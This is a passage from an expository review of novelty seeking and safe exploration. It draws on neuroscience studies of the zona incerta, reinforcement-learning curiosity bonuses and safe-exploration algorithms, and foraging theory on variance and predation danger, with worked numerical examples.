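Ogasawara, Sogukpinar and colleagues (2022), in *A primate temporal cortex–zona incerta pathway for novelty seeking*, tested whether monkeys seek novelty that gives no information about reward. Looking at one familiar picture replaced it with a picture the monkey had never seen, while looking at another replaced it with a familiar one. The monkey got the same juice at the same time either way. All four monkeys looked sooner at the picture that led to something new, and the three that could choose between the two preferred it.

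The researchers traced this preference to the *zona incerta*, a small region beneath the thalamus. There, 22 of 103 neurons responded more strongly on trials with novelty, compared with 1 of 32 dopamine neurons. In 11 sessions, a drug that silenced part of the zona incerta on one side of the brain reduced novelty seeking only towards the opposite side of the screen. A general loss of motivation should have reduced it towards both sides. In 17 sham sessions, the preference did not change significantly.

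Dopamine neurons may thus signal new information about reward without signalling novelty for its own sake. However, *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans* reports that people whose choices implied a larger novelty bonus had stronger novelty-related activity in the midbrain and ventral striatum. The results may differ because the monkeys' new pictures could never bring extra juice. Dopamine neurons also vary in function. In mice, those that project to the tail of the striatum respond to novelty but promote retreat.

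Mice use the zona incerta too. Ahmadlou, Houba and colleagues found that inhibitory neurons in its middle part are essential for a mouse's decision to investigate an object or another mouse (*A cell type-specific cortico-subcortical brain circuit for investigatory and novelty-seeking behavior*, 2021). According to Neuroscience News' *Brain Mechanism of Curiosity Unraveled*, activating the region increased interaction with new objects and other mice relative to familiar objects and food, while silencing it made investigation shorter and shallower. The review *Seeking motivation and reward* reports that manipulating this circuit changed only the more intensive kind of investigation.

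### Novelty, surprise, uncertainty and learning progress

"Curiosity" can refer to several motives, and what a learner keeps returning to shows which one is driving it. *Novelty* is how little experience the learner has of something, and *surprise* is how far an outcome departs from its prediction. *Uncertainty* is what the learner does not know before it looks, and *learning progress* is how fast its predictions are improving.

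| The learner seeks | Screen of random pictures | Lever with a learnable rule | Lever with a rule too hard to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | stays, if each picture counts as new | leaves once the lever is familiar | leaves once the lever is familiar |
| Surprise | stays | leaves once it can predict the lever | stays |
| Uncertainty that more data could reduce | leaves once it knows the pictures are random | leaves once it knows the rule | stays |
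| Learning progress | leaves when its predictions stop improving | stays while its predictions improve | leaves when its predictions stop improving |

The monkeys that chose early news wanted either to resolve their uncertainty about the drink or to have the pleasure of good news. They had seen the shapes many times and already knew what they meant, so they weren't seeking novelty or learning progress. They weren't seeking surprise either, because the size of the drink would have surprised them sooner or later anyway. The monkeys in the picture experiment did seek novelty, since their juice was certain. Neither experiment tested for learning progress, but a 2021 study by Ten and colleagues found some evidence that people seek it. That study inspired one of the newer exploration methods in RL.

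### Three bonuses for exploring agents

RL engineers add curiosity to an agent by paying it for exploring. At each step the agent receives

r = r_task + β × bonus,

where β sets how much the bonus counts. This helps most when the task itself rarely gives a reward, as in a maze that pays only at the exit.

A *count-based* bonus rewards novelty directly. A common form is

bonus = 1/√N(s),

where N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s. The bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. Counting works in a small grid, but a robot with a camera almost never receives exactly the same image twice, so every state looks new.

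A *prediction-error* bonus rewards surprise. The agent predicts what will follow its action and receives

bonus = ‖φ(s′) − φ̂(s′)‖²,

where φ(s′) is a summary of what it observed next and φ̂(s′) is its prediction of that summary.

*Random network distillation* (RND) uses prediction error to measure novelty. One neural network, f, has random weights that never change, and it turns each image into a list of meaningless numbers. A second network, f̂, learns to reproduce those numbers for the images the agent has encountered. The bonus is

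bonus = ‖f(s′) − f̂(s′)‖².

The second network predicts the first network's output accurately on images it has been trained on and poorly on unfamiliar ones, so the bonus is high where the agent has little experience.

### The problem of the noisy television

Suppose one button always lights a lamp and another lights it at random half the time. An agent starts by predicting 0.5 for both, a squared error of 0.25. If each press moves its prediction for the reliable button halfway to the outcome, the error falls to 0.063 and then to 0.016. For the random button, no prediction is better than 0.5, so the error remains 0.25. An agent that earns a bonus for prediction errors will keep pressing the random button.

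Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*, after an agent that cannot stop watching static on a screen. RND has the same problem, because the second network has not been trained on each new image of static. One remedy is to train several models and reward the agent when their predictions differ. The predictions differ at first, but with enough data all the models predict 0.5 for the random button and the bonus fades.

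Another remedy is to reward learning progress. For the reliable button, the first two improvements in the error are 0.19 and 0.05. For the random button there is no improvement, so there is no bonus. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, calculate progress as

bonus = g(o, a) − ε,

where ε is the logarithm of the current model's error and g is a second network's estimate of what ε would have been before the model's last update. They compared this bonus with several others on a task in which a simulated car explores a valley. In the noisy version, one extra action froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers. The table shows how much of the task's state space (the possible positions and speeds) agents covered with four of the bonuses, averaged over five runs.

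| Bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement between models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Prediction error | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Noise reduced coverage the least for learning progress, but without noise, two of the alternatives covered more. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version was also small compared with the variation between runs. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game that rarely gives a reward, the learning-progress agent performed reasonably well within 20 million steps, whereas RND needed at least 40 million.

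Learning progress is also hard to define. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) calls it an abstract target and describes prediction error and its change over time as only proxies for it. The paper's own proxy compares the change each new experience makes to the network's weights with the recent trend in those changes.

### When the unknown thing is dangerous

None of these bonuses accounts for danger, so each can lead the landing robot into the stairwell, just as optimism did. Rewarding learning progress does not help, because the robot can learn to predict stairs, unlike noise. Its predictions would improve greatly during its first fall, which would earn it a large bonus.

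An agent could subtract a danger penalty from its novelty bonus. Suppose a mouse passes an unfamiliar object every night, and each pass without harm counts as a safe encounter, even if the mouse only looks from a distance. After n safe encounters, its curiosity about the object is 8/√(n + 1) and the harm it expects is 10/(n + 1). Approaching the object also takes time away from feeding, which counts as a loss of 1. The mouse approaches if its curiosity is greater than the expected harm plus this loss.

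| Safe encounters | Curiosity | Expected harm | Total after the cost of 1 | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 10.00 | −3.00 | stays away |
| 1 | 5.66 | 5.00 | −0.34 | stays away |
| 2 | 4.62 | 3.33 | 0.29 | approaches |
| 8 | 2.67 | 1.11 | 0.56 | approaches |
| 24 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | approaches |
| 48 | 1.14 | 0.20 | −0.06 | has lost interest |

The mouse first avoids the object, then investigates it, and loses interest after 41 safe encounters. This order requires fear to fade faster than curiosity. If the rates were swapped, the total would never be positive, and the mouse would stay away like the timid mice in Shen and Dayan's model. Without a safe way to gather its first evidence, the mouse would never get past the first row.

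The mouse's behavior also depends on the starting values. If its initial curiosity were 12 instead of 8, it would approach on the first night, even though it expected the same harm. Whenever an agent combines curiosity and danger by adding them, a large enough curiosity bonus can outweigh any danger.

### Rewarding information within a safety limit

Some recent algorithms avoid this trade by treating safety as a limit. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, train an agent that first looks for the policy with the largest expected total of

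‖σ(s, a)‖,

where σ is the model's uncertainty about the result of taking action a in state s. Like other pessimistic planners, the agent may choose only policies whose expected cost stays within the limit under every model that fits its data.

In ActSafe, as in SOOPER, the agent gains more options by collecting data from uncertain but permitted actions. An agent that only pursued reward might never collect the data needed to show that a better policy is safe. After a fixed number of episodes, the ActSafe agent stops exploring for its own sake and starts working on the task.

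In simulated tasks with a pendulum and with a pole on a cart, the agent incurred no penalties for unsafe behaviour during learning. A version without the pessimistic limit and an earlier curiosity-driven method both incurred penalties, but ended with higher rewards. As and colleagues also tested agents that learned from camera images. These agents broke the safety limit much less than the standard methods did, but only after a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which unsafe behaviour carried no penalty. The theory assumes that the agent starts with at least one safe policy, and the warm-up substituted for that knowledge.

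Newer methods waste less exploration. The algorithm in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) reduces uncertainty only where it matters for the task, and returns to a known safe set when it finds nowhere informative to explore. SOOPER, by Wendl and colleagues, pursues task reward and information together from the start instead of having a separate exploration phase. This let them prove a bound on how much reward the agent loses during learning.

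### How animals set the balance

It is unclear whether animals combine curiosity and danger into a single total, as the mouse in the calculation does, or refuse some risks no matter how much they might learn. *The zona incerta in control of novelty seeking and investigation across species* (Monosov, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2022) describes mammals as seeking or avoiding new objects depending on the context, which leaves open how context determines which they do.

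The wiring of the zona incerta suggests another possibility, that curiosity suppresses defence. Ahmadlou and colleagues found that zona incerta neurons trigger deep investigation by inhibiting the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region involved in defensive behaviour. *Inhibitory medial zona incerta pathway drives exploratory behavior* (Sharma, Badenhorst and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar connection to the cuneiform nucleus, which helps to produce fast running during escape. Zona incerta neurons became more active when a mouse reared up or poked its head into a hole, and less active when it ran along a wall.

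When Sharma and colleagues used light to silence excitatory cells in the cuneiform nucleus, mice spent more time in the middle of an open arena, on the exposed arms of a raised maze and in a brightly lit chamber. Mice normally avoid such places, so the researchers recognise that the treatment may have reduced anxiety rather than increased curiosity. The mice also poked their heads into holes more often, which is more direct evidence of curiosity.

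Suppressing defence could be dangerous. *Zona Incerta GABAergic Output Controls a Signaled Locomotor Action* (Hormigo, Zhou and Castro-Alamancos, 2020) reports that exciting inhibitory cells in the zona incerta stopped mice from moving away when a signal warned them to, while inhibiting the same cells drove them to move away. A strongly curious mouse might therefore respond less well to a warning, although these experiments did not measure curiosity. The region's role may also be less specific, since *Zona incerta distributes a broad movement signal that modulates behavior* (Hormigo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports that it carries a general movement signal.

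These experiments did not vary danger and information together. Researchers could add a small chance of an air puff to the target that gives monkeys early information, then raise that chance until the monkeys no longer prefer that target. Repeating this with more valuable information would show whether monkeys accept more danger to get it or stop at the same level of danger each time.

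## Exploring outward from a place of safety

An animal can also limit danger by exploring the places near a refuge first. Many animals make short trips from the refuge and go further only once they know the way back. Suppose a mouse runs at 1 metre per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react, and sees a hawk 1.5 seconds before it strikes. If the mouse knows the direct way back, it can escape from up to 1.3 metres from its burrow. If it has to retrace a winding path twice as long, it can escape from only half that distance, 0.65 metres.

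### How rodents widen their range

A rat or mouse in an unfamiliar place soon adopts a *home base*, where it stays longest, grooms itself and rears up on its hind legs. *There Is No Place Like Home*, a review of home behaviour, credits this observation to Eilam and Golani. It also describes later work in which Golani and colleagues found that the animal leaves the base slowly, on a winding path with many stops, and comes back fast and directly.

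Fonio, Benjamini and Golani reported in 2009 that mice also add new kinds of movement in a regular order. They begin with repeated short trips, then travel along the wall, and only later cross open ground. Wexler, Benjamini and Golani (2018), in *Vertical exploration and dimensional modularity in mice*, attached wire mesh to the arena wall so that mice could also climb. The mice again started at the doorway and established a path around the edge. From this path they made trips towards the centre and up the mesh. They first climbed straight up, then travelled along the top.

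Following a wall makes it easy for a mouse to get home, because it can turn round and follow the wall back. From the middle, it would have to know which direction to run.

### Running to a remembered shelter

*Rapid Spatial Learning Controls Instinctive Defensive Behavior in Mice* (Vale, Evans and Branco, 2017) tested whether threatened mice run away from danger or towards safety. The researchers put mice in a circular arena with 20 identical holes, one of which led to a shelter. The mice found it during seven minutes of exploration. The researchers then projected a dark, expanding spot overhead, which mice fear innately, or played an ultrasonic sweep. Across 51 responses to the spot, 26 mice reacted after about 0.2 seconds on average and ran almost straight to the shelter. While foraging, they had taken paths about twice the straight-line distance.

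The researchers also changed the arena or the position of the threat to find out what guided the mice.

| Change | What the mice did |
|---|---|
| Spot appeared between the mouse and the shelter | all 10 mice ran to the shelter, towards the threat |
| Sound played while the mouse was in a shelter | 11 mice fled on 6% of trials, compared with 100% outside |
| Outer ring rotated, along with its landmarks | all 8 mice ran to the shelter's old position |
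| Shelter removed from the centre of the arena | mice ran to the centre and stopped there |
| Shelter moved to the opposite side | 4 of 9 mice ran to the new position on the first trial, and all 9 did so reliably after about four |
| Shelter closed | mice usually froze instead of fleeing |

The mice ran to where they remembered the shelter being, even after it was gone. They also found the location in complete darkness. They probably used *path integration*, in which an animal keeps a running total of its distance and direction from a starting point, although Vale and colleagues could not rule out landmarks beyond the arena.

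Mice could form this memory in one brief visit. Twelve mice that had visited the shelter only once before the threat, some for just 18 seconds, escaped as accurately as mice that had explored for seven minutes. Mice that had spent longer in the shelter reacted faster (correlation −0.46).

Mice do not need to practise escaping, which would be dangerous. In *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice*, Claudi, Campagner and Branco (2022) gave mice several routes to a shelter. When the mice met their first threat, after about ten minutes of exploration, they already preferred short routes that led towards the shelter. Escape also depends on a link between memory and defence. *Hippocampal-hypothalamic circuit controls context-dependent innate defensive responses* reports that silencing a pathway to the hypothalamus from the hippocampus, a region important for spatial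 memory, impaired mice's escapes to a shelter.

### Insects that study the way home

Bees, wasps and ants often have to find a small, inconspicuous nest entrance. *An 'instinct for learning'* (Collett and Hempel de Ibarra, 2023) reviews how they learn its position on their first few trips. A departing wasp turns back to face the nest and flies in widening arcs. Niko Tinbergen put a ring of pine cones around a wasp's nest, then moved the ring after the wasp had left. When the wasp returned, it searched for its nest relative to the moved cones, so it must have learned their position.

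The desert ant *Cataglyphis bicolor* goes only a few centimetres from its nest on its first trip and further on each later one. It flees back if an observer startles it. Ants can face the nest without recognising anything around it, because they use path integration. When researchers rotated the magnetic field around a nest, the ants turned to where the nest would have been according to the rotated field.

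Honeybees begin with short learning flights in a narrow sector, then go farther and in other directions. Researchers caught bees after their first flight and released them away from the hive. The bees returned faster from a direction they had explored than from one they had not. Insects also adjust their learning flights to how hard it is to get home. After an insect has trouble finding its nest, its next learning flight is much longer. *Bumblebees increase their learning flight altitude in dense environments* reports that bumblebees fly higher on these flights when the surroundings are cluttered.

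### Is the order about safety?

A mouse might keep to the wall because it is anxious, or because it sees poorly and relies on touch. Healthy rats widened their exploration over time, but rats with damage to the visual cortex did not, which suggests that the senses matter. Anxiety is less of a rival to the safety explanation, since natural selection could have favoured anxiety for keeping animals near cover.

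Some of the best evidence that safety shapes exploration comes from rats that researchers released in a parking lot. The rats stayed inside a small refuge and made trips from their home cage, but they galloped away from an ordinary landmark and did not come back. Yet on tables without walls, rodents set up home bases at the edge, which gives them no cover. *Security, Information, and Memory Determine Locomotor Exploration in Rattus Norvegicus* concludes that fear reduction alone cannot predict how rats explore. Lighting, sex and the stability of the surroundings affected their movements, and their choice of home base depended on familiarity as well as security.

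Rats also keep home bases when foraging in mazes they know well, as *Volumetric spatial behaviour in rats reveals the anisotropic organisation of navigation* describes. Returning to a familiar place may let an animal correct errors in its sense of position. The trips therefore probably help with both safety and orientation. These experiments did not measure survival, so they cannot show how much exploring in this order protects an animal. A useful test would be to close a mouse's refuge while it is out. If the length of its trips depends on having somewhere to run, its next trips should be shorter.

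### Growing a safe set

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) presents SafeMDP, an algorithm that follows a similar order. The robot starts on a few squares it knows are safe. It knows where each move leads, but not which other squares are dangerous. Every square has a safety score, which the robot can measure with some error by going there. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that predicts values from nearby measurements and gives a range for each, provides a cautious lower estimate l of each score.

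A new square s passes the safety test if some square s′ in the current safe set satisfies

l(s′) − L × d(s, s′) ≥ h,

where d is the distance between the squares, L is the most the score can change per unit of distance, and h is the minimum safe score. The robot must also be able to reach the new square in one move and return to the safe set through squares that pass the test.

Suppose the landing robot is on a 3 × 3 grid with rows A to C and columns 1 to 3. Its safe set is A1, which scores at least 4, and A2, which scores at least 3. The minimum safe score is 2, and the score changes by at most 1 per move. The robot can drive down a low step from A1 to B1, and another from A2 to A3, but it cannot climb back up either step. All other moves between neighbouring squares work in both directions.

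| Square | Lowest possible score | Passes safety test | One move away | Safe way back | Robot may enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3 | 2 | yes | yes | no | no |
| B1 | 3 | yes | yes | through B2 | yes |
| B2 | 2 | yes | yes | directly to A2 | yes |
| C1 | 2 | yes | no | through B1 and B2 | not yet |
| B3 | 1 | no | no | – | no |
| C2 | 1 | no | no | – | no |
| C3 | 0 | no | no | – | no |

The robot may now enter B1 and B2. A3 has the same lowest possible score as B2, but the robot would be stuck there. If the robot drives to B2 and finds that B2 scores at least 4, B3 must score at least 3 and joins the safe set. A3 joins too, because the robot can then leave it through B3.

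SafeMDP identifies the squares whose measurement could enlarge the safe set and sends the robot to the one it is most uncertain about. Turchetta and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the robot will very probably explore everything it can safely reach and never enter an unsafe square. It will not explore a safe room that it can reach only through a dangerous corridor.

In a simulation on a height map of Mars, the algorithm guided a rover that could climb slopes of up to 30°. The rover explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds. When the algorithm didn't require a way back, the rover soon reached a place with no safe path onward. Without the safety test, the rover crossed the rim of a crater and attempted an unsafe move. The successful version used less cautious settings than the proof requires.

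### From Mars maps to real machines

SafeMDP assumes that every move goes as planned, but real robots skid. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) allows a move only if every square where the robot might end up is safe, and requires a way back that still works if the robot skids again. In grid simulations where moves went as intended only 35% of the time, the robot reached its goal safely in all 80 trials. A successor to SafeMDP that ignored skidding succeeded in 35% of trials and entered unsafe squares in the other 65%. In a continuous space, where the new method relies on approximations, it violated safety limits in about 7% of trials, compared with 50% for the older method.

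Shinde and colleagues also tried the method on a real robot arm. The arm had to cross a table among Pringles cans of different weights without tipping any of them too far. It succeeded in both layouts, while an arm that went straight for the goal knocked cans over. This was a demonstration, and the second arm is a weak comparison. The method loses its guarantee of a safe return when there are several movable objects, because the safe area can shrink as they move.

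*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* expands a set of safe policies instead of a set of safe places. It plans pessimistically, checking each policy against a sample of plausible models. It gathers extra information only when pursuing reward would not provide enough. On a real race car, the method improved on its initial policy and stayed safe throughout three runs of online learning. A version that relied on the average prediction had higher costs. The car needed recordings of earlier real drives before it started, and the method assumes someone resets the car after each attempt.

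### Learning how to get back

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) avoids the need for a map of where each move leads by training two policies in turn. The forward policy attempts the task, then the *reset policy* tries to return the agent to its starting state. (A recovery policy, by contrast, only has to get the agent out of danger.) Before each forward action, the agent checks the action's value under the reset policy, Q_reset(s, a). If the reward is 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, this value estimates the probability of getting back. If the value is below a threshold Q_min, the reset policy takes over.

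If the threshold is 40% and the landing robot estimates a 30% chance of getting back up a ramp, it turns round. After practice on gentler slopes, its estimate rises to 60% and the robot may go down the ramp. Its trips grow longer as it gets better at returning, much as the ant's do.

In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced the number of manual resets by 78% without adding steps. A simulated arm that pushed a puck earned the same final reward as it did under standard training, with half as many manual resets. A simulated cheetah running on a cliff needed about a tenth as many. All these tests were in simulation. Eysenbach and colleagues also acknowledge that the agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has got stuck in that state or a similar one. They trained several value networks to make the estimates more reliable in new places. But in the grid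 world, agents that turned back whenever any network gave a low estimate failed to solve the task at high thresholds.

Other methods estimate directly whether the agent can undo an action. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), a person resets the agent and labels which of its recent states were irreversible. An agent that cannot recover stays trapped, so each recording of its states has at most one point where recovery became impossible. The person can find it by checking the middle of the recording, then the middle of the half that contains the change, and so on, which takes about ten checks for a recording of 1,000 steps. The agent then learns to give low values to actions that lead to irreversible states.

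*Learning to Undo* (2025) estimates reversibility from the agent's experience and adds a way to roll back a bad move. An earlier method looked only a short, fixed time ahead, so it could miss a way back that took longer. Rollback is easy in a simulator, but the landing robot has no comparable way to get out of the stairwell.

### Refuges, routes and gradual danger

A mouse can find its own refuge and remember it after one visit, whereas engineers have to give SafeMDP its first safe squares. SOOPER, the planner by Wendl and colleagues, uses the cautious policy it starts with as its refuge, so the robot can retreat by changing its behaviour instead of travelling to a particular place.

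Each way of getting back also has a different drawback. Path integration needs no map and works in the dark, but small errors add up over a long trip, so an animal has reason to return often. SafeMDP requires knowing in advance where every move leads. A reset policy can learn this through practice, but the agent can get stuck while practicing.

SafeMDP also works only if danger changes gradually from place to place. A mouse near its burrow can escape a hawk even when danger appears suddenly, because it relies on getting home quickly, not on predicting where the hawk will appear. But staying close to home does not protect it from a trap just outside the entrance. The two approaches therefore guard against different dangers, and a robot working among people would need protection from both.

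Such a robot would also have to notice when its way back disappears. *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* reports that mice were most likely to re-enter a maze within a minute of returning to their cage. One suggested explanation is that they had gone back to the cage only to check that the exit was still open.

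## How foraging animals weigh food against danger and uncertainty

A mouse that never leaves its burrow is safe from hawks, but it starves. Biologists who study how animals feed use the word *risk* for two problems. One is that food varies, so a patch may yield a lot on one visit and nothing on the next. The other is that something may kill the animal while it feeds. Separate names, *variance* for the first and *danger* for the second, are clearer because an animal can face either problem alone.

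### When a gamble improves the odds

Suppose a small bird needs 10 units of food by dusk to survive a winter night. One patch reliably gives 8 units over the day. Another gives 4 or 12 with equal probability, so it also averages 8. The bird is sure to starve if it feeds in the reliable patch, but survives half the time in the variable one. If it needs only 6 units, it is sure to survive in the reliable patch, but starves half the time in the variable one.

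The *energy-budget rule* generalises this example. An animal should prefer variance when its average intake falls short of its needs, and avoid variance when its average intake covers them. David Stephens derived the rule in 1981 by assuming that the bird's reserves at dusk follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If it needs R units, its chance of starving is

Φ((R − μ)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The bird should choose whichever option makes this smallest. With a mean of 8 units, the chances are as follows.

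| Units needed | Chance of starving, low variance (σ = 1) | Chance of starving, high variance (σ = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 69% |
| 6 | 2% | 31% |

The formula assumes that the bird commits to one option for the whole day. Kacelnik and Bateson's *Risky Theories* (1996) reports critics' objection that animals would then rarely gamble, since they would do so only on days when they would probably die. A bird that can switch options between meals has better odds. Suppose it needs 10 units from two meals, and each meal offers either a certain 4 or an even chance of 2 or 6. Two certain meals give 8, so the bird starves. Two gambles save it only if it wins both, a 25% chance. If it gambles on the first meal and takes the certain 4 after a win, it survives 50% of the time.

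Other changes to the model can reverse its predictions. An animal that could starve at any moment, not just overnight, should always avoid variance if it gains food on average. A well-fed animal may gain from gambling if spare energy would let it breed straight away. Kacelnik and Bateson complain that this variety makes the theory hard to test, because someone can always blame a failed prediction on the choice of model.

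### Juncos on a seed budget

The best-known evidence for the rule comes from juncos, small North American birds that eat seeds. *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)* (Caraco, 1981) reports that a captive junco ate 765 millet seeds a day to keep its weight steady, 163 in the first 90 minutes and 602 over the rest of the day. Caraco then withheld food for some hours and fed the bird at a fixed rate, which put it on course for a surplus, a rough balance or a shortfall.

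In each experiment, the bird chose between a station that always gave the same number of seeds and one that gave either of two numbers with equal probability. For example, one station always gave 3 seeds and the other gave 0 or 6. The bird made 24 training visits, then 25 free choices. Caraco counted a preference if the bird freely chose one station at least 18 times.

| Budget | Hours without food | Seeds per hour afterwards | Seeds by dusk (602 needed) | Preferred constant | No preference | Preferred variable |
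|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus | 1 | 120 | 900 | 26 | 6 | 2 |
| Balanced | 2 | 90 | 585 | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| Shortfall | 4 | 60 | 270 | 0 | 1 | 19 |

These results match the rule closely, but they come from four birds. Kacelnik and Bateson also criticize the method because the variable station varied in delay as well as in amount. Caraco made each bird wait longer after a large reward than after a small one to keep it on its energy budget. As a result, a lucky bird ended the day with hardly more food than an unlucky one. Choosing the variable station could not have saved the hungry juncos in the aviary, although the same habit might help them in the wild.

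A later experiment by Caraco's group avoided this problem by using temperature to change the birds' energy needs. Yellow-eyed juncos chose a station that gave either 1 or 7 seeds over one that always gave 4 on 60% of trials at 1°C and on 37% at 19°C. The shift is in the predicted direction but modest, and nobody knows how much it would improve a bird's survival. Kacelnik and Bateson also doubt that the birds knew the odds. Many settled into a pattern on the first day, after as few as eight forced visits to the variable station. An animal would need about 96 visits to estimate a probability near one half to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence.

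### Support that weakened

Kacelnik and Bateson reviewed 59 studies of 28 species. Nineteen of these varied both the amount of food and the animals' energy budgets. Hungrier animals shifted somewhat towards gambling in fourteen of the nineteen, but they switched fully from avoiding variance to preferring it in only eight. The reviewers suspected that other negative results had gone unpublished.

A later review, *Triumphs and trials of the risk paradigm* (Kacelnik and El Mouden, 2013), found that most studies did not support the switch and that the share of failures had grown over time. *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (Houston and Rosenström, 2023) reports their count as 10 of 35 studies finding the switch. An experiment with rats partly matched the rule. *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* reports that rats spent less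 time in variable patches than in steady ones when travel between patches was short, but treated both alike when travel was long and food therefore scarcer. The rule would predict a preference for variable patches if the rats were in real danger of starving, which laboratory rats seldom are.

Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, defend the rule by considering how much harm a wrong choice would do. Suppose a bird needs 6 units of food and averages 16, with a standard deviation of 4. Its chance of starving is 0.6%, so choosing the more variable option does it almost no harm, and natural selection against that choice is weak. By this reasoning, only animals near the starvation threshold should follow the rule reliably. That may explain why Kacelnik and Bateson found the predicted switches mainly in small birds, which carry few reserves, and not in pigeons.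 This reasoning also makes the rule harder to refute, because a study that finds no effect counts against it only if the researchers know how close their animals were to starving.

### Variance and the limits of memory

Some of these preferences may come from how animals remember, without helping them survive. Animals usually avoid variance in the amount of food but almost always prefer variance in the delay before it arrives. *Scalar utility theory* explains both preferences by assuming only that animals remember larger quantities less precisely.

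Suppose an animal's memory of an amount is typically off by a quarter, so it remembers 4 units to within about 1, 8 to within about 2, and 12 to within about 3. When it chooses, it draws one memory from each option and takes the larger. It picks the certain 8 over a remembered 4 about 96% of the time, and over a remembered 12 about 13% of the time, because the memory of 12 sometimes comes out low. Overall, it picks the certain option on 55% of trials. If the numbers are instead seconds of waiting and the animal takes the smaller, it picks the variable option on 55% of trials.

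This theory cannot explain why temperature would change a junco's preference. Houston and Rosenström add that when two options have the same average and one gives either a large or a small amount with equal probability, the theory always predicts that animals will avoid the variable option. Researchers have found that pigeons, rats, monkeys, apes and people prefer the variable option under those conditions.

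Learning is another possible cause. In the hot stove effect, animals abandon variable options after early bad luck. Even an animal that keeps sampling may give recent results more weight. If an option yields 0 many times and then 2 the same number of times, its average yield is 1, but such an animal values it at close to 2. If the order is reversed, the animal values it at close to 0.

Houston and Rosenström therefore recommend studying the order of an animal's choices as well as its overall preference. Rats tend to choose the variable option again after a win, and monkeys and people often leave it after a loss. A bird following the energy-budget rule would never leave the variable option because of a loss, since losing puts the bird further behind on energy. At least some animals that appear to be managing their energy reserves may just be repeating what worked last time.

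### The price of danger in uneaten seeds

Danger is easier to study because researchers can measure how much food an animal will give up to avoid it. They bury seeds in a tray of sand and let a wild rodent dig. The rodent finds seeds more slowly as they run out, and eventually leaves. The amount of seed left behind is the *giving-up density*.

According to the theory, the animal leaves when its rate of finding food falls to

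H = C + P + M,

a sum that *Interactions between multi-species marine predator aggregations and the energy landscape* also uses for hunting fish. C is the energy cost of foraging, P is the cost of danger, and M is what the animal misses by not doing something else. Each is measured in food, such as seeds per minute. *Hazardous duty pay and the foraging cost of predation* compares P to the extra wages that people demand for dangerous work.

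Suppose a gerbil finds a tenth of the remaining seeds each minute, and C and M add up to 5 seeds per minute. At a tray under a bush, where P is zero, it leaves when 50 seeds remain. At a tray in the open, it leaves when 100 remain. If the trays are close together and otherwise alike, we can infer from this difference that the gerbil needs an extra 5 seeds per minute to accept the danger of open ground.

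Animals may refuse some dangers no matter how much food they could gain. In an experiment, young steelhead trout needed more food to stay at a feeder in shallower water, where predators can reach them more easily. In water 20 cm deep or less, they refused to use the feeder however fast the food came. This is closer to a fixed limit on danger than to a trade-off, although fish that required much more food than the experiment offered would have behaved the same way.

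Animals can also make themselves safer by looking up from their food. Brown, Laundre and Gurung (1999), in *The Ecology of Fear*, modelled how much of its time a deer should spend watching for mountain lions. In one of their examples, watching half the time cuts the danger by two-thirds, and watching all the time cuts it by only a little more. A deer that knew where the lions were could eat undisturbed until one arrived, but a deer that doesn't know has to stay partly alert all the time, so it eats less even on days when no lion comes.

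### Danger per unit of growth

Some animals must choose between a good feeding place and a safe one for weeks on end. Suppose a young fish has to gain 100 grams before it can breed. If a patch lets it grow by g grams per day and it has a chance μ of dying there each day, it needs 100/g days, and its chance of surviving is about

e^(−100μ/g).

The fish survives best where μ/g, the danger per gram of growth, is lowest.

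| Patch | Growth per day | Danger per day | Days needed | Danger per gram | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeds | 2 g | 0.2% | 50 | 0.10% | 90% |
| Open water | 5 g | 1.0% | 20 | 0.20% | 82% |
| Open water with fewer predators | 5 g | 0.4% | 20 | 0.08% | 92% |

The weeds are better than the ordinary open water, even though growth takes more than twice as long in the weeds. If the open water has fewer predators, it becomes the better choice, even though it is still twice as dangerous per day as the weeds.

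Gilliam and Fraser (1987), in *Habitat Selection Under Predation Hazard*, tested a version of this rule with young creek chub in a stream. The fish had a refuge without food and two feeding areas with different numbers of worms and large, cannibalistic adults. Under the model, a fish that needs a fixed amount of food should rest in the refuge and feed wherever the ratio of danger to food is lowest. Gotceitas, in *foraging and predator avoidance*, writes that the rule successfully predicted which patch the fish chose, and that models in which animals only maximise their energy intake often fail when patches differ in danger.

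The rule holds only if the fish has no deadline, loses nothing by breeding later and is in no danger of starving. If winter arrives in 30 days, the weeds alone provide 60 grams. The fish does best by spending about 13 days in the ordinary open water and 17 in the weeds, which gives it an 85% chance of reaching 100 grams alive.

### Having more to lose

How much food an animal demands for facing danger also depends on its condition. In a simplified form of the theory,

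P = μF/v,

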